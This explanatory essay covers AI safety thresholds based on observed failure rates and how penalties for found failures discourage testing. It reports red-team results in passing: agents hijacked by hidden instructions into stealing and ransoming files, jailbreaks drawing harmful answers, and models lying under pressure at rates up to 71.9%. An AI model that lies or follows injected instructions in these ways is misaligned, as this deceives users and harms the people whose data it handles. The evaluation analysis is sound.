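# Safety thresholds based on observed failure rates and the incentive to test less

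## What an observed failure rate measures

A safety threshold is a limit, set in advance, that determines whether a company may release a product or keep it in use. Some thresholds are based on tests in which testers try to make the product fail, count the failures, and pass it if the figure is low enough. Such limits have a long history in public health, food inspection, water supply and vehicle testing, and governments and companies have begun to write them for artificial intelligence (AI). Their shared weakness is that the number of failures found depends on both how dangerous the product is and how hard the testers looked.

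An observed failure rate can depend a lot on how hard testers look for failures. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, describes an experiment on an AI agent. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and file storage, and an attacker can try to hijack it by hiding instructions in a message or web page that it will read. The agent in the experiment ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had released the previous October. The strongest attack from an existing public test set worked 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time.

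CAISI applied no pass mark. If a rule had allowed release below 20%, the same agent would have passed with the old attacks and failed with the new ones.

### Observed and true rates

The *observed failure rate* is the number of failures found divided by the number of tests run. The *true failure rate* is the rate at which the system would fail across all the uses or attacks that the rule covers. The observed rate is at best an estimate of the true rate, which nobody sees directly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction between an AI model's accuracy on the questions in a test and its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. It notes that two models may differ significantly on the test without differing significantly on the wider set.

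Much AI safety testing is *red teaming*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as an exercise in which people or automated systems attack a system to find its weak points. Red teamers usually report an observed failure rate called the *attack success rate*, the share of deliberate attempts that get the system to do what it should not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because many researchers count harmful requests rather than attempts, and score a request as a success if any one of several attempts works.

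The same paper lists three things a tester must specify before there is any true rate to estimate: a criterion for success, the population of harmful requests from which the test draws its sample, and the attacker's resources, information and constraints. An agent therefore has one true hijacking rate against people who copy old attacks and another against specialists who study it closely. CAISI's 11% and 81% could both be accurate, each for a different kind of attacker, and the 11% is misleading only if the rule was meant to protect against the specialists.

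*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that industry thresholds for cyberattacks often do not specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert, and that tests without expert attackers may underestimate the risk.

### Failures found and search effort

*Search effort* is the time, skill, money and access that testers spend looking for failures. *Detection probability* is the chance that a given search effort finds a failure that exists. If a product has N flaws and a search has the same probability p of finding each one, then on average

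failures found = N × p.

If a product has 100 flaws and a search finds each with a probability of 20%, testers should expect about 20 findings. If they report only 10 the next year, that count fits several explanations. The developer may have repaired half the flaws (50 × 20%), or all the flaws may remain and the search may have become half as effective (100 × 10%). The product could even have 200 flaws now, with the search finding only 5% of them, so that the findings halved while the number of flaws doubled.

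Ecologists have long had this problem when counting animals. *Identifying, reducing, and communicating uncertainty in community science*, an article on surveys of alien species, notes that a place with few animals and a high detection probability can yield the same count as a place with many animals and a low one. The usual model treats each count as a draw from a binomial distribution, in which each of N animals is detected independently with probability p. Repeated counts help somewhat, because different combinations of N and p can give the same average count but different amounts of variation. For example, 100 flaws that each have a 20% chance of being detected give an average count of 20 with a standard deviation of 4, while 40 flaws with a 50% chance give the same average with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Distinguishing these standard deviations takes a great many repetitions,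 and the article warns that joint estimates of abundance and detection stay very uncertain even with many counts.

*Partitioning Detectability Components in Populations Subject to Within-Season Temporary Emigration* calculates detection probability by multiplying the chance that an animal is available for counting by the chance that an observer detects it if it is. The distinction applies fairly well to product testing. A flaw that appears only when someone writes in Zulu is unavailable to a team that tests only in English, however long the team works.

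Even when a test can expose a flaw, it may take many tries. If each try has an independent chance q of exposing it, the chance of at least one exposure in K tries is 1 − (1 − q)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when q is 1%, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of seeing the failure. The researchers also put 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model. With one answer per request, their automated grader judged none of the answers harmful. With 100 answers per request, it judged at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. The grader was itself a language model that nobody had validated for this use, though an informal reading by one of the researchers gave a similar figure, about 42%.

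Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000, but it will occur about 1,000 times a day in a model that answers a billion queries daily.

An observed failure rate also depends on the grader. Automated graders miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones, and the balance of these errors can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each truly fail half the time, with a grader that is right on 80% of the answers from both. Because the grader mostly misses failures on one system and mostly raises false alarms on the other, it reports average failure rates of 46% and 60%. A 50% limit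 would pass the first system and fail the second, even though they are equally unsafe.

Mozilla found more security bugs in its Firefox web browser when it improved its search for them. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) reports 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla had built an automated search around AI models and then put a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, into it. That model found 271 of the bugs fixed in a single April release, Firefox 150, of which Mozilla rated 180 as high severity. It also found some of the bugs fixed in other releases that month. Some of the 423 bugs may have been new, but among the examples Mozilla published, one had been in the browser for 15 years and another for 20. Anyone who judged Firefox by the monthly count would have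 concluded that it was at least fourteen times more dangerous in April than in 2025, even though the count rose because Mozilla was finding and fixing more bugs.

Mozilla's account also includes the opposite case, in which finding nothing was a good sign. In earlier years, outside researchers had escaped the browser's sandbox, the sealed-off process that handles web pages, by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's privileged part. Mozilla responded by freezing those objects by default. Its engineers then saw in the logs of the AI search that the models had tried this route many times without success. Because Mozilla had a record of these attempts, the lack of findings is evidence of a safer product.

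### Kinds of threshold

A *count threshold* is triggered by the number of failures found, regardless of how many tests were run. Under a *failure-rate threshold*, the decision depends on whether the observed failure rate is below a set figure. Suppose a system fails 5% of tests of a certain kind. A developer who runs 100 of them will find about 5 failures, and one who runs 1,000 will find about 50. A count threshold of 10 would penalize only the developer who tested more. A failure-rate threshold removes that unfairness, since both developers would report about 5%. But the rate still depends on how difficult the tests are. If a developer replaces half of them with tests that the system almost never fails, the rate drops to about 2.5% even though the system hasn't changed.

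Both kinds differ from the thresholds most common in writing on AI regulation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three types, each a predefined value above which a developer of highly capable general-purpose AI needs additional safety measures. *Compute thresholds* refer to the amount of computation used to train a model, *capability thresholds* to what the model can do, and *risk thresholds* to the likelihood and severity of harm. The table compares them with the two kinds of threshold based on failures. The examples for those two are invented.

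| Threshold | What people measure | Example | Effect of weaker testing on the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Calculation used in training | 10^25 floating-point operations, in the EU's AI Act | None |
| Capability | What the model can do | Automating cyberattacks on reasonably hardened targets, in OpenAI's 2025 framework | Can lower it, if testers fail to bring out what the model can do |
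| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | One catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, in US aviation | Can lower it, if the estimate leans on the tests |
| Failure rate | Failures per test | Under 5% of attacks succeed | Lowers it if the tests get easier or allow fewer tries |
| Count | Failures found | No more than ten serious failures | Lowers it |

A failure rate is only one input to a risk estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. An attack success rate is evidence about the second factor. At a 1% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, a thousand attempts a year cost society $100,000 and a million attempts cost $100 million. The harm per success varies just as widely.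 CAISI's average attack success rate was 57% over five hijacking tasks, which ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing and deleting a user's five largest files and demanding a ransom.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled of their three kinds of threshold, but also the hardest to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reported that developers still mostly used capabilities as a stand-in for risk and did not express the risk itself as likelihood and severity.

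Koessler and colleagues argue against risk thresholds partly because they may reward artificially low estimates. When an AI's release depends on an estimate, everyone involved knows that a high one could prevent it, and the process is uncertain and subjective enough for a company to reach the result it wants and make it look plausible. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require more, and more diverse, assessors, including some from outside the company. They also suggest breaking a risk into steps and giving each step to a different assessor, so that no one produces the final number alone. For a biological attack, one assessor would estimate how much the AI helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the agent, and so on up to the agent's release.

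Their warning concerns estimates that rest on judgement, but the same problem affects observed failure rates. Calculating the rate is simple division, which leaves less to judgement, but the developer still chooses which tests to run. A developer that searches less for failures can report a low rate without misstating any figure.

### Why regulators and companies use them anyway

Safety thresholds are attractive partly because a company commits to them in advance. A company that has built a model and wants to sell it has, as Koessler and colleagues put it, strong incentives to argue in hindsight that the risk is acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes that argument harder. A threshold also ties the test to a decision, whereas a company can commission a risk assessment and not act on it.

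Outsiders can also check a number and compare it with someone else's, which is often impossible with the thresholds in companies' own safety policies. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyberattack thresholds of three leading developers as of early 2026. Google DeepMind's depended on additional expected harm "at severe scale", OpenAI's on what the model could do, and Anthropic's latest policy had none. Companies also often rely on private tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. If one company adopts a weaker or vaguer threshold, its competitors come under pressure to match it. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum with a shared measurement procedure, which would make companies' thresholds comparable, open to independent audit and, if some body had the power to act, enforceable. A maximum failure rate on a named test fits that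 description well, which helps explain why some AI rules already contain one.

A shared procedure can miss attacks tailored to a particular model. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested hijacking attacks much better than the version before it, and a fixed test made up of those attacks would have correctly recorded the improvement. But it would have missed the attack that worked 81% of the time, which red teamers found only by tailoring their attacks to the model. If a regulator lets red teamers do this for every system, the failure rates come closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, but they become less directly comparable, because a difference between two developers may come from their systems or from the skill of the teams that attacked them.

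## AI safety rules that set a maximum failure rate

Failure-rate thresholds are still uncommon in AI safety rules. China has one in its national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services. xAI, the American developer of the Grok models, had two in its safety policy from August 2025 until June 2026. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots on their share of unsafe answers, though a bad grade does not stop a company from releasing its chatbot. The European Union's Code of Practice and the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their limits in words, mostly as capability thresholds.

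| | China's GB/T 45654-2025 | xAI: restricted questions | xAI: honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest failure rate | 10% | Just under 5% | Just under 50% |
| What counts as a failure | An output with any of 31 risks | An answer to a restricted question | A lie under pressure |
| Who writes the tests | The standard names nobody | xAI and SecureBio | Authors of a public benchmark |
| Number of tests | At least 1,000 | xAI gave no number | xAI gave no number |
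| Who grades them | People, and separately software | xAI did not specify | xAI did not specify |
| Repeat attempts | No stated limit | No stated limit | No stated limit |
| Result of failing | Non-compliance, with no stated penalty | No release, unless the benefits outweigh the risks | The same |

### China's national standard

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), requires at least 90% of a model's outputs to be acceptable. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public. An output fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets,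 and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, concern services with stricter safety requirements, such as medical information. All failures count equally, so an answer that promotes terrorism lowers the score as much as one that breaches business ethics.

An appendix requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the answers by hand. They also check the answers to at least 1,000 questions with software such as keyword lists and classifiers. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable under each method, so a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. A risk with only 20 questions makes up 1% of a 2,000-question bank, so a model could fail every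 question about endangering someone's health, for example, and lose only about one percentage point.

The minimums for the separate risks add up to 1,130 questions, so the builder of a 2,000-question bank can choose the subjects of the other 870. The appendix also sets no minimum difficulty. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 15% of hard questions and 1% of easy ones. It would almost certainly fail on a bank of only hard questions. If 870 of the questions were easy and the rest hard, the expected failure rate would drop to about 8.9% and the model would probably pass. Random sampling stops testers from picking out the easy questions, but it doesn't stop the builder from putting many of them in the bank.

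The appendix does not specify who should write the test questions. The standard applies to service providers, and regulators and outside evaluators may also use it as a reference. A provider can therefore assess itself with questions it wrote itself, for instance when it repeats its in-house assessment after an important model update, while a regulator may use a different set. The generative AI developers Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with universities and government bodies.

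The standard also leaves open whether a provider may test a model on the same questions used to improve it. The clause on training suggests that providers build a bank of questions that can draw risky outputs from the model, use it to improve the model, and then test again. The bank for the 90% test has a different name, but neither clause requires the two banks to hold different questions. The appendix calls for monthly updates to the test bank but sets no minimum number of new questions. If a provider used one bank for both purposes, a pass could partly reflect how well the model had learned those questions.

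A model could get a perfect score on the 90% test by refusing to answer anything. To prevent this, the standard requires two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions that the model should refuse and one of questions that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse and at most 5% of those that it should answer, which allows 15 mistakes in each sample of 300. The questions that it should answer cover subjects that a cautious company might want its model to avoid, including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as ethnicity, gender and health.

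A model complies with the output rules only if it meets all of these figures. The procedure does not limit how often a provider may try again, although assessors check that the training records include safety test results. The standard attaches no penalty to failing, but one of its purposes is to support the government's filing and registration of AI services that can shape public opinion, and a failed assessment could affect that process. The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended, not mandatory. The 90% figure is in the main text, while the refusal rates and the sizes of the question bank and sample appear only in an appendix "for reference". The English translation, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in 2026, carries a note that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid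 turnover of models in the Chinese industry.

The same standard sets failure-rate thresholds for training data. Before a provider collects data from a website or other source, it must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, human reviewers must check a sample of at least 4,000 items and find at least 96% of them acceptable. Providers may use keyword lists for the first check. A list that detects fewer violations lets more sources pass, so a provider with a worse list can keep more of its data.

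### xAI's two limits and their removal

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, made two failure rates into conditions for releasing a model. The first concerned restricted questions about biology and chemistry, of which a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20. xAI developed the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The framework did not give their number or name a grader. Nor did it specify whether testers would ask directly or use *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A model that answers 1 direct question in 20 may answer many more from someone who knows a good jailbreak.

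The second condition was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark. Testers ask the model neutral questions to find out what it believes, and separately put it in a situation that pressures it to lie. xAI counts a lie when the model explicitly contradicts a consistent belief under pressure. The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the total number of questions. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do answers to questions on which the model has no consistent belief. A model could therefore stay under 50% while answering only a small minority of the questions honestly.

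Critics objected that 50% was far too high. They also argued that MASK mainly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions pressure it to, which is weak evidence about whether it would secretly pursue its own goals. They added that the score would become less meaningful if xAI optimised for it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (30 December 2025) kept both limits and did not address these objections.

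By then xAI had released a model that exceeded the second limit. Six days after the August framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI wrote that the result raised no serious concerns, because it intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It added that its safety training might have raised the rate by teaching the model to answer any question that showed no clear sign of a prohibited purpose. But the card acknowledged that people can use the model for general chat, and the framework made no exception for coding models.

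The card does not mention the 50% limit. Both of xAI's 2025 frameworks had a clause acknowledging that a release's expected benefits might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. xAI could have tried to justify the release that way, but the card doesn't include that argument. A clause like this weakens a threshold considerably, because outsiders can't predict from the figure alone whether the company will hold a model back.

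The result could also depend on which mode of a model xAI tested. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), Grok 4 Fast can skip its reasoning step to answer more quickly. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its online model catalogue, gives dishonesty rates of 47% with reasoning and 63% without it. Only the rate with reasoning was under the limit, and the framework did not specify which mode counted.

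Outsiders had even less information for checking the first limit. The Grok Code Fast 1 card gives no result for the questions that xAI developed with SecureBio. It reports that the model answered practically none of the harmful requests in a broader internal test, even with jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, a public benchmark of malicious tasks for AI agents, the answer rate was 17%. The model would therefore have met a limit of 1 in 20 on the internal test but not on AgentHarm.

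xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, contains neither limit. xAI now reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, allows for a safety margin, and makes an overall judgement that takes into account how reliable the tests were. The framework gives no figures for the tiers and no reason for dropping the old limits. In August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) nevertheless reported that the company's latest model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for knowledge useful in biological and chemical weapons. The card cites the June framework as the source of those thresholds, but a reader who looks there will find no number to compare with the model's scores.

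xAI still tests for dishonesty, but with a different way of grading. The Grok 4.6 card uses a variant called MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. There is a reasonable case for the change, because a model that plays a salesman on request isn't necessarily stating its own belief. The reported rate was 1.9% for Grok 4.6, compared with 27% for Grok 4.20 under the earlier grading in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The newer model may be more honest, the grading may be more lenient, or both. The card does not give a score under the old method, which would have helped to separate the two.

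A published number also creates a legal risk for the company. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator could show much more easily that a model with a 71.9% dishonesty rate broke a 50% limit than that a company had departed from its own "overall judgment".

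It is not known whether this influenced xAI. The company may have rewritten its policy just to fit the EU's Code of Practice, which the June framework refers to repeatedly. But xAI had removed numbers before. Stelling and colleagues point out that an early draft of the policy contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

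### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons sets no fixed maximum failure rate for most of the grades in AILuminate, its benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. In version 1.0, released in December 2024, a response fails if it violates MLCommons' guidelines on any of twelve hazards, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation and suicide. MLCommons keeps the official set of about 12,000 prompts secret and gives developers a separate set for practice. A group of language models evaluates the responses.

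A chatbot earns the highest of five grades, "Excellent", if fewer than 0.1% of its responses violate the guidelines. The other four grades depend on how its violation rate compares with that of a reference system, which MLCommons put together from openly available models. "Very Good" means less than half the reference rate, "Good" means between half and one and a half times the rate, "Fair" means between one and a half and three times, and "Poor" means more than three times.

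Relative grades partly correct for the difficulty of the test. Suppose MLCommons wrote harder prompts that doubled a chatbot's failure rate from 3% to 6% and the reference system's from 2% to 4%. The chatbot would still fail one and a half times as often as the reference system, so its grade would stay the same. Under a fixed limit of 5%, it would go from passing to failing. The correction works less well if the new prompts are much harder for one system than for the other, and it doesn't apply to the top grade, which has a fixed limit of 0.1%. Developers also can't improve their grades by writing an easier test, because MLCommons chooses the official prompts.

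### Limits without a failure rate

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, meaning those large enough to affect society as a whole. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The Code sets no maximum failure rate. Developers write their own acceptance criteria, using measurable risk tiers defined mainly by what a model can do. They add a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. xAI's June framework follows this pattern. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar structure, with tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control over AI.

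Company policies usually set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons or to automate AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in every policy it studied in August 2024. By December 2025, when METR published an update, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had such a policy. Google DeepMind's is based on "critical capability levels", and Flynn, King and Dragan announced a third version that covers more kinds of risk in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version came out in February 2026, has no maximum failure rate either.

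Unlike a fixed percentage, rules of this kind let an assessor consider the quality of the tests. Under xAI's old framework, a model that answered 4% of the restricted questions passed, however easy the questions were. Under the new one, a low rate on a weak test should count for less. But xAI itself decides how much less, so Koessler and colleagues' warning about self-serving risk estimates applies here too.

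Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much the twelve companies' policies commit them to. They wrote 65 criteria based on established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each policy on each criterion from 0% to 100%. One researcher gave the first score and two others reviewed it. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%.

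Every company scored below 25% on defining a *risk tolerance*, the greatest risk it is willing to accept. On the researchers' scale, 25% describes a policy that partly addresses a point but gives few details. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Some companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

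xAI was among the companies below 25%, even though its August 2025 framework contained two explicit numbers. The reason may be that neither number describes an amount of harm. In Stelling and colleagues' scheme, a company should first decide how much harm it will tolerate and how likely that harm may be. It then sets pairs of thresholds, one for how dangerous the model is and one for how well the safeguards work. For example, if a model could help a novice make a pathogen, its safeguards might have to block 99% of attempts to get that help. The company would also have to explain, with a model of the risk, why 99% is enough to keep the expected harm within its tolerance. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 could have served as a threshold for safeguards, but xAI never explained why it chose 1 in 20 over 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

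The scores cover companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practice, and a policy scores higher for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too lax. SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Some of the policies, including Anthropic's and xAI's, have changed since the study.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes the decisions, but only 28% on risk analysis, which includes setting and justifying thresholds. A regulator looking for a well-justified failure-rate threshold would therefore have had little to copy from the industry.

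## Why a penalty for detected failures discourages looking for them

When a test reveals a serious failure, the developer may have to postpone a release, pay for new safeguards or abandon the product. If the developer misses the failure, it may lose more, but only if the failure later causes harm that people trace back to the developer. A developer that cares only about money is therefore better off not looking for flaws if it expects finding one to cost more than missing it. Economists and legal scholars have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly in connection with product safety and corporate crime.

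### The value of searching a little harder

Suppose a new AI system has a serious flaw with probability q. The developer chooses its search effort e, which costs c(e) and finds the flaw, if there is one, with probability d(e). If the developer finds the flaw, it pays T for delay and safeguards, and these remove the danger. If it misses the flaw, there is a probability h that it later loses L in compensation, fines and lost business. Its total expected cost is

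q × [d(e) × T + (1 − d(e)) × h × L] + c(e).

A little more effort raises the detection probability by d′(e) and the cost of searching by c′(e). Whenever the extra effort finds a flaw, the developer pays T and avoids an expected loss of hL. The marginal value of effort to the developer is therefore

q × d′(e) × (hL − T) − c′(e).

Searching can pay only if hL is greater than T. Otherwise the developer loses by searching even if the search is free.

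For example, suppose q is 30%, h is 10%, L is $200 million and T is $50 million. Missing the flaw costs the developer $20 million on average and finding it costs $50 million, so finding it leaves the developer $30 million worse off on average. Raising the probability of detection by one percentage point raises the chance of finding a flaw by 0.3 percentage points, which costs the developer an average of $90,000 on top of the cost of testing.

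Suppose the harm would cost society $1 billion. Missing the flaw would then cost society $100 million on average. Finding it would save $50 million after paying for the delay and safeguards, so the same percentage point is worth +$150,000 to society. Society should be willing to pay up to that much for a test that the developer would turn down even if it were free. The gap is wider if part of the $50 million is a fine, because a fine only moves money from the developer to the government.

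The developer's loss from better detection also grows with q, the chance of a flaw. If that chance is 60%, each additional percentage point in the chance of detecting the flaw costs the developer $180,000. The penalty therefore discourages testing more when the developer has more reason to expect a flaw.

Under a failure-rate threshold, the expected penalty for finding another failure depends on how close the system is to the limit. Suppose that exceeding the limit would cost the developer $250 million, and that one more serious finding would raise the chance of exceeding it by 20 percentage points. The expected penalty for that finding is $50 million. If the system were far below the limit, or had already exceeded it, another finding would cost little beyond the repair. The incentive to stop looking is therefore strongest for systems near the limit, where regulators most need accurate results.

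A developer that searches hard for failures under such a rule acts against its financial interest. It may still search, because many people who test AI systems care about safety and the same tests can help improve the product. But the financial interest can affect ordinary budget decisions, such as whether to hire a second red team, even if nobody decides to hide a danger.

### When searching pays

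Fairly small changes to the example make searching worthwhile. The table shows how much one more percentage point of detection is worth to the developer, excluding the cost of the search.

| Case | Expected cost of missing the flaw | Cost of finding it | Value of one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $20 million | $50 million | −$90,000 |
| Repair costs $5 million, with no other penalty | $20 million | $5 million | +$45,000 |
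| Developer is liable for the full $1 billion | $100 million | $50 million | +$150,000 |
| Outsiders raise h from 10% to 30% | $60 million | $50 million | +$30,000 |
| Lost customers add $400 million to L | $60 million | $50 million | +$30,000 |

Mozilla's search for bugs in Firefox resembles the case where failures are easy to repair. Mozilla could fix most bugs in an ordinary update, attackers were likely to look for any it missed, and nobody blocked a release over the 423 bugs it fixed in one month. T also tends to be lower early in development, when a repair delays nothing. A developer might therefore search willingly for months and lose interest shortly before release.

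Even when searching for failures is profitable, the developer may search too little. If a repair costs $5 million, raising the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $45,000 to the developer and $285,000 to society. If that increase costs $100,000, the developer won't pay for it, even though the benefit to society exceeds the cost.

Full liability would remove this gap, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the developer in the example had assets of $400 million, its expected loss from a missed flaw could not exceed $40 million. That is still less than the $50 million cost of finding the flaw, so increasing damages would not make the search worthwhile. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion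 in damage, or in a way that earns more but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. If the developer must pay for any harm regardless of fault, it has no financial reason to choose the safer way, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

### Known and unknown flaws

A developer could also find a flaw, tell nobody and release the system anyway. If courts treated this the same as failing to find the flaw despite an honest search, the developer would face the same expected loss of $20 million as before. It could then lose nothing by searching except the cost of the search, since it could repair the flaws that were cheap to repair and ignore the rest.

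But a known and ignored flaw can cost a company much more than an unknown one. As Ramakrishnan notes, punitive damages depend on how badly the judge and jury think the defendant behaved. Suppose the developer would lose $400 million, rather than $200 million, if it turned out to have known about the flaw. Ignoring a known flaw would then cost $40 million on average, which is less than the $50 million for delay and safeguards, so the developer would still ignore it. But it would be $20 million worse off than if it had never looked, and a percentage point of detection would be worth −$60,000.

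If the loss for a known flaw were $800 million, ignoring it would cost $80 million on average, so the developer would pay for the delay and safeguards instead, which is presumably the purpose of the law. But each extra percentage point of detection would then leave the developer $90,000 worse off, as in the original example. Harsher punishment for ignoring a known flaw makes developers more likely to act on the flaws they find, but it also gives them another reason to avoid finding any.

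Ignorance is not a complete defence, however, because a court can hold a company responsible for *constructive knowledge*, meaning what it should have known. Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knew, or should have known, was too harmful for anyone to use. If courts reliably applied this standard to flaws that reasonable testing would have revealed, the developer in the example would risk $800 million whether or not it looked. Missing the flaw would cost $80 million on average and finding it would cost $50 million, so each extra percentage point of detection would be worth $90,000.

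Courts probably could not do this reliably for AI. They would have to work out what a skipped test would have found, and most of the people who could tell them work for the developers or have ties to them. But plaintiffs already use limited testing as evidence of negligence. In one lawsuit, the estate of a teenager who died by suicide alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release GPT-4o a day before a Google launch. It also alleges that the company's chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. If such suits succeed, skipping tests will become more expensive.

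Ramakrishnan nevertheless expects that any form of liability for damages will to some extent discourage developers from investigating and disclosing harms. This happens in other industries too, but it is more troubling in AI because governments and the public depend on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or independent experts need the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating properly.

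### Corporate crime and internal monitoring

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) examines a similar problem in companies whose employees commit crimes. Under the traditional American rule, a company is liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it forbade those crimes and tried to prevent them. The rule is meant to make companies watch their employees, but a company that does so uncovers crimes that the government might never have noticed, and it may then have to pay for them.

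*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) distinguishes two effects of a company monitoring its employees. Monitoring deters some crimes (the *deterrent effect*) but makes the remaining ones more likely to be detected (the *liability enhancement effect*). In the paper's example, five employees commit a crime if the company doesn't monitor them, and the authorities detect each crime with probability 1/5. If the fine for each detected crime is F, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F. Monitoring deters two of the five employees but raises the detection probability to 1/2, so the company expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring. It is therefore better off not monitoring, however large the fine. A larger fine strengthens the incentive not to monitor, because monitoring adds 0.5F to the expected fines.

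In a milder version of the example, monitoring reduces the number of crimes from five to two and raises the detection probability only to 1/3. The company's expected fines fall from F to two thirds of F, so it has some reason to monitor. But if the government sets the fine at three times the harm of one crime, to make up for the two thirds of crimes that go undetected, monitoring saves the company only an amount equal to the harm of one crime. Because monitoring actually prevents three crimes, the company will monitor less than it should.

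Arlen and Kraakman think it is risky for a company to monitor its staff and expect to keep the results to itself, because the government can demand the company's records and may reward employees who report crimes. They mention that the government obtained evidence against Princeton Newport, a securities firm, from the firm's own documents and recordings of its traders' telephone calls. The government could use an AI developer's test logs in the same way.

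The comparison with AI is imperfect because employees may behave better when they know they are being watched, whereas looking for flaws in an AI system does not make the flaws rarer. A developer benefits from testing only if it repairs the flaws it finds. The problem is therefore worse for AI than for corporate crime when flaws are hard to repair, but milder when repairs are easy, because a company can fix a software flaw more easily than it can undo a crime.

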